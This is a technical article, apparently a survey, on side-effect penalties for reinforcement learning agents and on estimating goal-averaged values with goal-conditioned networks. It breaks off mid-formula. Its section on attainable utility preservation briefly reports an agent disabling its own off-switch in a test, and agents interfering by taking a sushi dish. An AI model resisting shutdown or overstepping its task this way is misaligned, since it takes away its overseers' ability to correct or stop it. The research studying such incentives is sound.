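# Goal-conditioned value functions and successor features for estimating side-effect penalties over many possible goals

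## Side-effect penalties that average over possible goals

A side-effect penalty is a term in an artificial agent's reward function that lowers the reward when the agent causes damage its task did not require. The usual example is a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room because its reward function doesn't mention the vase. Designers can't write a rule for every kind of damage, so several researchers measure damage indirectly. They estimate how much the agent has reduced what it or someone else could still achieve, and average that loss over many possible goals.

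The average is hard to compute because a large environment has far too many goals to train a separate learner for each one's optimal value function, which gives the best achievable score for that goal from every situation. Goal-conditioned value functions take the goal as an input. Successor features record what a policy leads to, so the same record can be scored again for a new goal. Both methods share one model across goals, which makes the average practical to compute but restricts the goals it can cover.

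### A room with a vase

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Suppose a room has a three-by-three grid of floor squares, with a vase on the center square. A robot starts on the square halfway along the left-hand wall and has to reach the one halfway along the right-hand wall. If it steps on the center square, the vase breaks for good.

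A *state* is a full description of the situation, here the robot's square and the condition of the vase. The robot can stand on eight squares while the vase is whole and nine once it is broken, so the room has 17 states. An *action* is what the agent can do in one time step, here moving one square in any of four directions or staying put. The *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step, here 1 for arriving at the right-hand square, where the task ends, and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives after n steps by γⁿ. Here γ is 0.9. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from there on, and the *optimal value* V* is the value under the best policy.

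Going straight through the vase takes two steps and has a value of 0.9² = 0.81. Going around it takes four steps and has a value of 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, so a robot with only this reward will always break the vase.

A *goal* g is any reward function that someone might want maximised. In the simplest case it pays 1 for reaching one particular state and nothing otherwise. Its optimal value is then

$$V^*_g(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_g(s)}\right],$$

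where N_g(s) is the number of steps the best policy needs to get from s to the goal. For the goal "robot on the right-hand square, vase whole", the value from the start is 0.66. From any state with a broken vase it is 0, and the same goes for every other goal that needs the vase. This drop is what the penalties measure.

### The general penalty

At each time step t the agent is in state s_t, takes action a_t and receives

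$$r(s_t,a_t)\;-\;\beta\sum_g P(g)\,f\big(V^*_g(b_{t+1})-V^*_g(s_{t+1})\big).$$

Here r is the task reward, and the coefficient β sets how much side effects matter. The *goal distribution* P(g) is the weight that the penalty gives to each possible goal. The penalty compares the agent's actual state with a *baseline* state b, usually the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. If f(d) is max(d, 0), the penalty counts only losses, and if it is |d|, the penalty counts both losses and gains.

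In the vase room, the formula treats all 17 states as equally likely goals, counts only losses, and uses one step of staying put as the baseline. If the robot's first step breaks the vase, the values of the eight whole-vase goals fall from between 0.66 and 1 to 0. The nine broken-vase goals become slightly easier to reach, which the formula ignores. The losses total 6.53, and dividing by 17 gives a penalty of 0.38. If the robot instead steps sideways along the wall, some goals become one step farther away and others one step nearer, and the penalty is 0.06.

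With β at 1 and penalties discounted in the same way as rewards, the total reward minus penalty is 0.44 for the route through the vase and 0.53 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. With β at 0.5, the totals are 0.62 and 0.59, so the robot breaks the vase. The preferred route changes at a β of about 0.64. With β above about 5, the total penalty exceeds the total reward on every route, so the robot never moves.

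Outside toy environments, nobody can work out those limits in advance. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who helped devise two of the penalties below, told the AI safety podcast AXRP that the default procedure is to start with a high coefficient and lower it until the agent starts doing something. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that the agent can then go straight from doing nothing to doing harm. The more recent method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the coefficient while the agent runs, with statistical guarantees on the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

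### Three penalties in one notation

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) treats every state as a goal, weights all goals equally and counts only losses in reachability. The figures for the vase room are therefore relative reachability figures. If the discount factor inside V*_g is 1, the value is the probability of ever reaching the goal. Walking round the vase then incurs no penalty, because the robot can undo every step.

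A simpler penalty, used in earlier methods, checks only whether the agent can still get back to its starting state, so it is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Krakovna and her co-authors compared this penalty with the averaged one in a gridworld, a toy environment of squares like the vase room, in which the agent must push a box out of its way. Any push makes the starting state unreachable, so the simpler penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid pushing the box into a corner from which it can never come out. Agents with that penalty took the shortcut and wedged the box in the corner, while agents with the averaged penalty pushed it somewhere it could be moved back from.

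Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the states with a finite set of auxiliary reward functions, which need not be about reaching anything. They call the method attainable utility preservation (AUP). It works with Q-values: Q*_g(s, a) is the best achievable score for goal g if the agent starts in s and takes action a first. The penalty for an action adds up

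$$\left|Q^*_g(s,a)-Q^*_g(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

over the auxiliary set, where ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and divides the total by a scaling term. In a later version, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use a plain average. If a goal's reward depends only on the current state, the gap between the two Q-values is just γ times the gap in V*_g between the two states that can follow. So this is the general formula again, with f(d) = |d|.

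The penalty applies to gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve goals, so that the agent is discouraged from preventing its own shutdown. An agent about to be switched off can achieve almost nothing, so disabling the switch increases its ability to achieve nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In Turner et al.'s off-switch test, the losses-only variant did disable the switch. The drawback of penalizing all change is that it also discourages changes people would like.

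Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that side effects matter because someone may later want another task done in the same place. They therefore give the agent a bonus of β times the average of V*_g(s) over all goal states. The agent gets the full bonus when the current task ends and a fraction 1 − γ of it on every earlier step, as if each step had probability 1 − γ of being the last.

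A bare bonus has a nasty consequence. If a person is about to eat some sushi, the tasks that involve the sushi are about to vanish, and the agent profits by taking the food away. To prevent this, the 2020 paper adds an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start, and the bonus for a goal pays out only once both agents have reached it:

$$V^*_g(s,b)=\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_g(s),\,N_g(b))}\right].$$

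In a deterministic environment, this equals the smaller of V*_g(s) and V*_g(b). Subtracting that smaller value from V*_g(b) gives max(V*_g(b) − V*_g(s), 0), the loss that relative reachability penalizes, so the bonus and the penalty give the same incentives. Krakovna and her co-authors prove that in this case an agent without a task can do no better than follow the baseline. The result fails in random environments, and she still considers that case open.

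| Penalty | Goals, all with equal weight | Changes that count | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | reaching each state | losses | did best with doing nothing on the latest step |
| Attainable utility preservation | a finite set of reward functions | losses and gains | doing nothing on the latest step |
| Future-task reward | reaching each state | losses | doing nothing since the start |

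### What to compare with

The choice of baseline, shown in the last column, matters because the world changes by itself. In the 2018 experiments, a sushi dish travelled along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person while the agent had an unrelated errand. When the baseline was the starting state, which is the obvious choice, both the relative reachability agent and the attainable utility agent took the dish off the belt. Krakovna calls this *interference*.

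Comparing with a world in which the agent has done nothing since the start removes that incentive but gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose the task is to lift a vase off a belt before it falls off the end. In the do-nothing world the vase is broken, so even after collecting its reward, the agent is penalized for the difference until it puts the vase back on the belt. Turner et al. avoid this *offsetting* with a stepwise baseline, which compares only with what would have happened had the agent skipped its latest action.

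The stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, doing nothing just before the vase lands would not stop it from breaking, so the agent isn't penalized for the break. The usual fix is to simulate several steps of inaction after both the action and the skipped action and compare the results. But in 2020 Krakovna and colleagues gave a case where this fails. An agent opens the door to go shopping, and leaving it open will let the wind knock over a vase. The simulation penalizes the agent for the vase once, when the door opens, whether or not the agent then closes it, so the agent has no reason to close it. The future-task reward therefore uses inaction since the start as its baseline and relies on the task reward to discourage undoing the task.

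Neither kind of inaction is necessarily safe. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, where doing nothing causes a crash. They regard choosing the baseline as an unsolved problem, and Krakovna said much the same on the podcast. Every penalty requires estimates of V*_g in at least two states per step, one of which the agent never entered.

### Whose goals, and why nobody knows them

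Turner and his co-authors focus on the designer's own goal. They assume that the reward function given to the agent is probably wrong somewhere and that the designer will correct it later, and they want the agent to still be able to do well by the corrected version. The designer cannot put that version on the list of possible goals because nobody has written it yet. In the future-task setting, the unknown goal is the agent's next task.

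In both cases the agent itself would carry out the goal, which is a limitation. A tall robot can still reach keys it leaves on a high shelf, but the person who lives there cannot. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a probability distribution over the value functions of others, which can represent several agents or several guesses about one. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that relative reachability and AUP measure lost options from the agent's perspective, when they should protect what humans can do. They add that human goals change and may be impossible to identify, so they would rather cover a very wide set of goals than guess the current one. At minimum, they require every state to satisfy at least one goal in the set.

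Weighting everything equally is still a choice. Lindner and his co-authors imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. Because the penalty ignores toxicity, the system may well choose a reaction that produces less waste in total but more that is toxic. Krakovna told AXRP that a useful impact measure probably can't ignore human values altogether. One way to include those values is to choose a P(g) that gives more weight to goals that are likelier or matter more to people, and the 2018 paper suggests learning a weight for each state from human feedback. All of this assumes that the method used to compute V*_g can handle the chosen P(g).

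### What one table per goal costs

The vase room has 17 goals and 17 states, so its table of V*_g(s) has 289 entries. The table becomes far larger even in a toy puzzle where an agent pushes two identical boxes around a 10 by 10 grid. The agent can stand on any of 100 squares, and the boxes can occupy the other 99 in 4,851 ways, which gives 485,100 states. If every state is a goal, the table has 485,100² entries, about 235 billion, and takes 0.94 terabytes at four bytes each. Learning normally uses Q-values, which need a separate entry for each action, so five actions bring the total to 4.7 terabytes. With a third box there are 15.7 million states, and the V* table alone takes close to a petabyte.

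In *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling worked out in the 1990s how much memory and computation a table of distances from every state to every goal needs. Its size grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states. One step of experience can update every goal at once, because the move from one state to the next is the same whatever goal the agent was pursuing. But the work per step grows with the number of states times the number of actions, which comes to about 2.4 million table look-ups on the two-box grid. The update in Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 experiments can take even more computation, since one newly discovered move may shorten the route between any pair of states. They call the exact form intractable beyond gridworlds. In the 2020 experiments, the exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. Only a neural-network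 version, which avoided side effects less reliably, could run on it.

The 2020 agents estimated the sum from ten randomly drawn future tasks, which makes the sum quick to compute, but each new draw brings other goals that also need values. Training a single network on all goals has a similar problem if every piece of experience has to pass through it once per goal. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, timed this approach on a game with 512 goals, such as collecting wood or standing next to a tree. The approach ran 264 times slower than their own network, which outputs the values for all goals in one pass. Their network needs an output for every pairing of goal and action, which is practical for 512 goals, but on the two-box grid it would need 2.4 million outputs.

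AUP reduces computation by using only a handful of goals, but this covers fewer possible goals. A method that averages over many goals has to estimate values for all of them with one model, preferably including goals not listed during training.

The value estimates also have to be accurate in states the agent has rarely visited. The penalty for breaking a vase depends on the values of states where the vase is broken, but a robot that has learned to walk around vases gathers almost no experience of those states.

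The differences in value that these penalties measure are small. If an action moves a goal from n steps away to n + 1, V*_g falls by γⁿ(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and a goal 50 steps away, the drop is 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.01 in either of the two values being compared is enough to hide it.

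## Why the average over goals cannot be computed from an average goal

The average over goals cannot be computed by averaging the reward functions, weighted by each goal's probability, and training one ordinary agent on the result. This shortcut could be applied to any goal distribution, and it would reduce the table for the two-box grid from 235 billion entries to 485,100, one for each state. Most of the reasoning behind it is sound, but one step is wrong.

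### The shortcut, premise by premise

Start with a single policy π that never changes. From state s, add up the discounted time that the policy spends in each state x, so that a visit n steps from now counts for γⁿ. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, call this list of numbers the *visit distribution* and write it f with the policy and the starting state attached. If the reward depends only on the state, the policy's value is the reward of each state times the discounted time spent there, summed over all states:

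$$V^{\pi}_R(s)=\sum_x f^{\pi,s}(x)\,R(x).$$

Changing the reward function leaves the visit distribution alone, because the policy stays the same. So value is linear in the reward. Averaging over goals with probabilities P(g) then gives

$$\sum_g P(g)\,V^{\pi}_g(s)=V^{\pi}_{\bar R}(s),\qquad \bar R(x)=\sum_g P(g)\,R_g(x).$$

For a fixed policy, the average of the values exactly equals the value of the averaged reward. Successor features use this equality.

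The penalties use optimal values, though, and each goal has its own best policy. They need the quantity on the left below, while an agent trained on the averaged reward learns the one on the right:

$$\sum_g P(g)\,\max_\pi V^{\pi}_g(s)\;\;\ge\;\;\max_\pi \sum_g P(g)\,V^{\pi}_g(s).$$

The left side takes the maximum inside the average, so each goal gets its own policy, while the right side uses one policy for all the goals.

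### An example with two dead ends

Suppose an agent in state s can wait there or step to A or B, and it can never leave A or B once it arrives. The goals "reach A" and "reach B" are equally likely, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| | at s | at A |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal value for "reach A" | 0.9 | 1 |
| Optimal value for "reach B" | 0.9 | 0 |
| Mean of the optimal values | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Value of the averaged reward | 0.45 | 0.5 |

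From s, each goal is one step away, so each has a value of 0.9. At A, one goal is complete (value 1) and the other is impossible (value 0). Moving to A lowers the mean value from 0.9 to 0.5, and a side-effect penalty should discourage it.

The averaged reward is 0.5 for arriving at A and 0.5 for arriving at B. An agent in s can collect only one of these, a step later, so its value is 0.45, while an agent already at A has 0.5. The shortcut therefore reverses the ranking and treats the irreversible move as a small improvement. This also happens with uneven odds. If "reach A" has probability p, the mean of the optimal values is still 0.9 at s and is p at A, and the shortcut gets the order wrong for any p between about 0.47 and 0.9.

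The shortcut never overestimates the average optimal value over goals. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a proof, credited to Jacob Stavrianos, that the optimal value of a sum of two reward functions is at most the sum of their optimal values. An underestimate would do no harm if it were the same in every state, since the penalties only compare states. But the shortfall is 0.45 at s and zero at A, where the agent has no choices left. The shortcut omits the value of being able to choose a different course of action for each goal, which is what a side-effect penalty tries to protect.

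In the vase room, if all 17 states are equally likely as goals, the averaged reward is 1/17 in every state. The shortcut therefore gives a value of about 0.06 everywhere, whether or not the vase is broken. The true mean of the optimal values falls from 0.80 to 0.46 when the robot's first step breaks the vase.

Random reward functions have the same problem. Turner, Smith and their co-authors consider rewards drawn independently for each state, uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that can't leave its state, for example because it is shut down, expects a reward of 1/2 per step. An agent that can either stay where it is or move next door and stay there can pick the better of two draws and expect 2/3 per step after the first. Averaging the rewards first gives 1/2 in every state, which makes shutdown look as good as having a choice. The original AUP experiments drew their auxiliary functions from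 the same uniform distribution, 30 at a time by default. Averaging 30 of them gives a reward that is mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 in every state, so a penalty based on that average would preserve very little.

### Losses need a separate comparison for each goal

Most of the penalties need more than the correct average of optimal values. Suppose the agent would end up at B if it did nothing, but it goes to A instead. The mean optimal value is 0.5 in both places, so the difference between the averages is zero. But the value of "reach B" has dropped from 1 to 0, and the value of "reach A" has risen from 0 to 1. Averaged over the two goals, a penalty on losses should be 0.5 and a penalty on all changes should be 1.

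The general penalty applies f to each goal's difference before summing, whereas taking the difference of the averages lets gains on some goals offset losses on others. In the vase room, the average drops by 0.34, but the losses alone come to 0.38, and gains and losses come to 0.43 when both are counted as positive. For both choices of f, a penalty computed from the averages never exceeds the proper penalty, and it can be zero when the proper penalty is large.

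Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about *empowerment*, which measures how reliably an agent can reach many different states. If an agent swaps the sushi on the conveyor belt for a vase and the vase breaks, its empowerment may stay the same because it has gained access to some states and lost access to others. A penalty for reduced empowerment would then miss the broken vase.

The difference can change what an agent does. In an example from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, several agents enter a room at different points, and each wants to play with a doll. The first one to act decides where to leave it. If its reward includes the average of the others' values, it moves the doll closer to most of them. If each of those values is capped at its starting level, the agent leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would leave one of the others worse off.

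Without a reference agent, the future-task bonus needs only one number per state. Adding the reference agent removes the agent's reason to take the sushi, but it also requires a separate comparison for every goal.

### When averaging the rewards first is right

The shortcut is valid if the same fixed policy applies for every goal. Alizadeh Alamdari and her co-authors use it for other agents that act alongside the learner and don't change their behavior. Their formula adds the others' expected rewards to the learner's own, so it needs no value functions for them. In one experiment, two agents each had to make a box in a workshop with a single key, and the second agent followed a script. When the first agent gave no weight to the second's reward, it left with the key, and the second's total reward was −123. With any weight above 1/90, the first agent returned the key, which lowered its own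 total by one point and raised the second's to −33.

A fixed policy is simple, but it describes only what others will do. A penalty meant to keep options open must also count what they could do. Someone who finds the key missing might look for another way in, and someone whose plans change next week might want a tool that the fixed policy never uses.

Averaging is also right for an agent that must commit to one policy before it learns the goal. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir infer a probability distribution over an expert's possible reward functions from the expert's behavior. They prove that the best single policy under this distribution is the optimal one for the mean reward. In the example with two dead ends, an agent that never learns the real goal can't do better than 0.45 from s, so the shortcut is correct for that agent.

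Side-effect penalties instead assume that the agent will know the goal by the time it pursues it. An agent that learns the goal before it moves gets 0.9 from s, and 0.45 of that is the value of keeping both options open until it learns the goal.

Another narrow exception is that goals with the same optimal policy can be replaced by their average. Turner's thesis also shows that if a policy is optimal for two reward functions, it is optimal for any mixture of them with non-negative weights. But a penalty exists because goals have different optimal policies, and finding out which goals share one usually means solving them first.

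### Drawing a sample of goals

The average can't move inside the reward function, but the program can estimate it without adding up every term. At each step, it can draw a few goals from P(g), compute f(V*_g(b) − V*_g(s)) for each, and use the mean as the penalty. It must use the same goals for the baseline state b and the actual state s. With separate draws, a losses-only penalty would punish the agent for differences between goals, even after an action that changed nothing.

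A penalty estimated from a random sample of goals is *unbiased*, meaning that its expected value equals the average over all goals, even if the sample is small. Krakovna and her co-authors drew ten goals in their 2020 experiments. If an action ruins 1% of the goals, ten draws miss all of the ruined ones with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and the agent receives no penalty for the damage. When the sample does include a ruined goal, it usually includes only one, so the penalty is ten times too high. These errors cancel on average.

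The noisy penalty only needs to be right on average, because the linearity that is misapplied in the shortcut does hold here. The penalty is part of the agent's own reward, and for any one policy, the expected total of the noisy penalties equals the total of the expected penalties. Q-learning and similar methods move their estimates a small way towards each new sample, so the noise averages out over many steps. If the agent takes the damaging action 1,000 times during training, it draws 10,000 goals. About 100 of them, give or take ten, will be ruined, so the estimated penalty will be within roughly 10% of the correct figure.

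Penalties for rarely tried actions are harder to estimate. After 30 attempts, the agent still has a 5% chance of having seen no ruined goal. If it underestimates the penalty for this reason, it will tend to take the action more often and so discover the mistake, but if it overestimates the penalty, it may avoid the action from then on and never correct the estimate. Sampling noise during training therefore probably makes the agent more cautious, but that doesn't help when a single accident is enough to cause the harm.

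The number of draws needed doesn't depend on how many goals there are. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample mean, guarantees an error below 0.01 with 95% probability after about 18,400 independent draws. The same number is enough for a thousand goals or for the 485,100 in the two-box grid.

This assumes that new goals are drawn at every step. A fixed sample of 30 single-state goals has a 74% chance of missing an effect on 1% of goals, in which case more training would never reveal it. AUP uses a fixed set, but Turner and colleagues found that five random reward functions were enough in their gridworlds. They take this as support for the idea that optimal values for different goals rise and fall together.

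The size of the damage may partly explain this. In the vase room, eight of the 17 states require an intact vase, so a patient agent with a random reward function has an 8/17 chance that its favorite state is one of them. The chance that all five functions favor broken-vase states is about 4%. Five random functions would be much more likely to miss a vase that mattered to only one goal in a hundred.

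Sampling goals avoids computing the full sum, but each sampled goal still needs its own V*_g, and errors in those values don't cancel the way sampling noise does. Computing values only for the sampled goals saves little. On the two-box grid, drawing ten goals at each of a million steps would give ten million draws, about 20 for every goal in the environment, so the program would need nearly the whole table of values.

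Ramachandran and Amir faced the same computational problem when they sampled reward functions, because each sample needs an optimal Q-function. They therefore moved through the space of reward functions in small steps. As long as the old policy stays optimal, the linear formula gives the new values. When that policy stops being optimal, a few rounds of policy improvement usually produce a new optimal one. Their method requires knowing how the environment works, and each reward function must be close to the last. Consecutive goals drawn at random may be very different, since one may need both boxes in the top corner and the next may need them at opposite ends of the grid.

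## Universal value function approximators

Computing a value for every sampled goal takes either many learners or one model that covers all the goals. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, ran many learners in parallel on one robot's stream of experience, one learner per question or goal, so every new goal needed a new learner. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, instead used one neural network V(s, g), called a UVFA, that takes both the state and the goal as inputs. Nearby goals tend to have similar values, just as nearby states do, so a network trained on some goals may give usable values for others.

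### Two ways to put the goal in

The simplest design joins the descriptions of the state and the goal into one long input and passes it through an ordinary network, which outputs the value. The other design has two networks, or streams. One turns the state into a short list of numbers φ(s), the other turns the goal into a list ψ(g) of the same length, and a simple function combines them. These lists are *embeddings*. If the function is a dot product, the value is

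$$V(s,g)=\phi(s)\cdot\psi(g)=\sum_i \phi_i(s)\,\psi_i(g).$$

A two-stream network needs less computation than a joined network to evaluate a penalty. If the penalty samples ten goals per step and uses each goal's value in the actual state and the baseline state, the joined network runs 20 times. The two-stream network runs φ twice and ψ ten times, and the 20 dot products add almost no computation. If the goals come from a fixed list, the program can compute their embeddings once and store them.

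A plain dot product also makes the average over goals very cheap:

$$\sum_g P(g)\,V(s,g)=\phi(s)\cdot\sum_g P(g)\,\psi(g).$$

The program averages the goal embeddings once, then computes any state's mean optimal value across goals with a single dot product. This is valid, unlike averaging the rewards, because the network has already learned the optimal value for each goal separately. The method works for the future-task bonus without a reference agent, but not for a penalty on losses in value.

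Schaul et al. also describe a symmetric version, in which one network serves as both streams. It suits environments where getting from s to g takes as long as getting back. It would be badly unsuited to a side-effect penalty because it must assign the same value to breaking a vase and unbreaking it.

### Training from a table or from experience

One way to train the two streams starts with a Horde, in which separate learners estimate the values of a limited set of training goals. These estimates go into a table with a row for each recorded step of experience and a column for each goal. Matrix factorization then finds short embeddings of the rows and columns whose dot products approximate the entries. Finally, each stream learns by ordinary regression to predict the matching embedding from a description of the state or goal. In a small gridworld where the true values were supplied, this was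 about ten times faster than training the whole network on the values directly. However, the method still needs a separate learner for every training goal.

The other way does without the Horde. The program picks a recorded move, in which action a led from s to s′, picks a training goal g at random, and shifts Q(s, a, g) toward

$$r_g+\gamma\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a',g),$$

where the second term drops out once the agent has reached g. This is Q-learning with one more input. The target contains the network's own estimate for s′, which is called *bootstrapping*, so errors can feed on themselves. Schaul and his co-authors found that learning easily became unstable. They needed either much smaller learning rates or a more restrictive way of combining the embeddings, and chose γ raised to the power of the distance between φ(s) and ψ(g), which keeps every value between 0 and 1.

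Value estimates learned by bootstrapping fall slowly towards zero when a goal is impossible. Once the vase is broken, every step gives zero reward for the goal "vase whole", but this doesn't distinguish it from a possible goal, which also gives zero reward until the last step. The estimate falls only because each round of updates multiplies it by γ. If it starts at 0.5 in every broken-vase state and γ is 0.99, it takes about 390 rounds to fall to 0.01. If a neural network represents the values, updates for whole-vase states, where the same goal has a high value, can push the estimate back up in the meantime.

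### Learning from the goals an agent reached by accident

A more basic problem with random goals is that an untrained agent almost never reaches them. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) illustrates this with a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 at every step until the row matches a target pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so the agent almost never gets a reward other than −1.

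Their remedy is to store each episode a second time with a goal that the agent did reach. An episode that failed to reach g still shows how to reach the state where it ended. The swap is valid because, as in Kaelbling's tables, the environment responds the same way whatever the goal. A standard deep Q-learning agent solved the puzzle for up to 13 bits without this *hindsight relabelling* and for up to 50 with it. The network had one hidden layer of 256 units and could have seen only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10¹⁵ patterns at 50 bits. A small network can represent the optimal value in this puzzle because that value depends only on how many bits differ from the target.

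The same method worked on a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a spot out of reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. The underlying algorithm nearly mastered all three tasks with relabelling but learned none without it. The best substitute goals were four or eight states from later in the same episode, and goals drawn at random from all past experience did worst. On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after retraining with noise in the box's position.

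That ranking suits a side-effect penalty poorly, because the agent could always reach a state from later in the same episode, so these pairs never combine a broken vase now with a whole vase as the goal. Training on them alone leaves out the pairs whose value should be zero. The agent's original goals, which the method also keeps, can supply some of those pairs, and random goals can supply others. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) extends relabelling from exact states to sets of states, which would suit a goal like "vase whole, robot anywhere".

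### What the 2015 networks did with unseen goals

Schaul and his co-authors tested their networks mainly on small gridworlds, scoring the resulting policies from 0 for random moves to 100% for optimal ones. In one test they trained on a random half of the states as goals and tested on the other half. With embeddings of only seven numbers, the network reached what they call a useful level of quality on the unseen half, where every goal had training goals close by.

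In a harder test, the network was trained on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze and tested on goals in the fourth, where it had only started episodes during training. It scored 24% (± 8 points), clearly better than chance. "Universal Value Function Approximators" presented this result as a sign that such transfer was feasible, but it would be a poor basis for a side-effect penalty that depends on goals in the fourth room.

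"Universal Value Function Approximators" treats eating each pellet in Ms. Pac-Man as a goal, and trains its network on the outputs of 29 of the 150 separate learners. For five other pellets, the network's value maps looked much like those of the separate learners, though the paper reports no measure of similarity. Direct bootstrapping worked well once the network had trained on about a quarter of all state-goal pairs, but its behavior was not fully optimal. Further training on new goals needed about 1,000 samples to match the results of 100,000 from scratch.

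In the four-room maze experiment in "Universal Value Function Approximators", short embeddings were enough for optimal behavior, but lengthening them further kept reducing the error in the values. To act well, an agent only needs to rank its actions correctly for one goal at a time. A penalty depends on the sizes of values, often compared between states that differ slightly, so an embedding long enough for good behavior can be too short for a good penalty.

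### The field since OGBench

Most recent work reports results on *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which an agent learns to reach goals purely from recorded experience. It has eight types of environment, including mazes for simulated ants and humanoids, a robot arm that rearranges cubes, and a board of buttons. In the original results, the best of six methods succeeded 68% of the time with one cube, 40% with two, 4% with three and never with four. In the giant ant maze, where the recordings held only short trips that the agent had to join together, the best score was 2%.

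In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested four standard methods on four hard tasks, with up to a billion recorded steps per task, and no method solved all four. Making the networks about 35 times larger, at 591 million parameters, helped only in some cases. They attribute the failures to the long chain of bootstrapped updates between a distant goal and the current state. They tested this explanation on a row of up to 4,096 states where a wrong action sends the agent back to the start. Errors in the Q-values grew with distance from the end of the row, and 64-step updates had much smaller errors than one-step updates.

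Shortening the chain helps, though *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning only from segments of fixed length can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data. Another approach uses the fact that the way from s to g through a waypoint w can't be shorter than the best way from s to g. In values, this reads

$$V^*(s,g)\;\ge\;V^*(s,w)\,V^*(w,g).$$

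*Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) builds long-range values from shorter ones in this way. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) also splits each recorded route in half repeatedly and trains the shortest pieces first. A 3,000-step route then needs about 12 levels of updates, where one-step bootstrapping may need 3,000. On the five hardest long-distance OGBench tasks, this raised the best average score from 55 to 64. OGBench scores measure how often the agent reaches the goal, not how accurate its values are, but Jeon and Lee also plotted the learned distances to a goal in the giant humanoid maze and found them close to optimal.

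Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, made the network deeper instead. Their agents collected their own training data, and going from 4 layers to as many as 64 improved performance by factors of 2 to 50, often in a sudden jump at some critical depth. In a maze, the 4-layer network gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in the way, while the 64-layer network's values followed the corridor. After training only on starts and goals at most 3 units apart, the 64-layer network sometimes reached the farthest goals in a maze that spans 6 units. However, a deep network learned no more than a shallow one from data that a shallow network had collected, and on OGBench's fixed datasets 4 layers were often best.

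Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, found the same leak through walls and traced it to the form of the network. The leak stopped when they replaced a plain network with a *quasimetric* one, in which distances obey the waypoint rule but can be longer in one direction than in the other. This improved results in mazes but tended to worsen them on the robot arm. Their own design outputs the negative distance between a state embedding and a goal embedding, each produced by a separate network, and scored best on 20 of 22 OGBench datasets.

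The leak would probably be worse with a vase than with a wall. The same room with the vase whole or broken may differ in only one input number, so a network that generalizes between similar inputs will give both states similar values for every goal.

Random events are a separate weakness. In the original OGBench results, a quasimetric method scored 86% on a large maze but 4% on a maze of the same size with random teleporters. The method treats every recorded outcome as one the agent could bring about at will, so it counts a lucky teleport as a reliable shortcut.

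### Ten objects that can break

How long an embedding has to be depends on the environment, and irreversible damage is a hard case. Suppose there are ten objects, each of which is either whole or broken for good, and breaking one takes a single step. Ignoring where the agent stands, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 conditions, so the table of values has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. With γ at 0.9, the table for one object is:

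| | Goal: whole | Goal: broken |
|---|---|---|
| Now whole | 1 | 0.9 |
| Now broken | 0 | 1 |

Each entry of the full table is the product of ten numbers from this small table, one for each object. If any object that the goal needs whole is broken, the product is 0.

When the conditions are listed by number of broken objects, every entry on the diagonal is 1 and every entry below it is 0, because broken objects never mend. Such a table has full rank, meaning no row is a weighted sum of the others. Dot products of n-number embeddings can only produce tables of rank n or less, so reproducing this one exactly takes embeddings of 1,024 numbers, as long as a row of the table. A good approximation still needs long embeddings. The best possible embeddings of 56 numbers leave 18% of the sum of squared values unexplained, and their typical error is about 0.07, while the average entry in the table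 is 0.04. Cutting the unexplained part to 1% takes about 385 numbers.

The same table is tiny if the network multiplies over objects. It then needs four numbers per object, or 40 in all, and it could learn them from experience of each object separately, without ever seeing most of the 1,024 conditions. Two streams can do it too if the output is a power of γ. Write sᵢ = 1 if object i is broken now and gᵢ = 1 if the goal has it broken, and let

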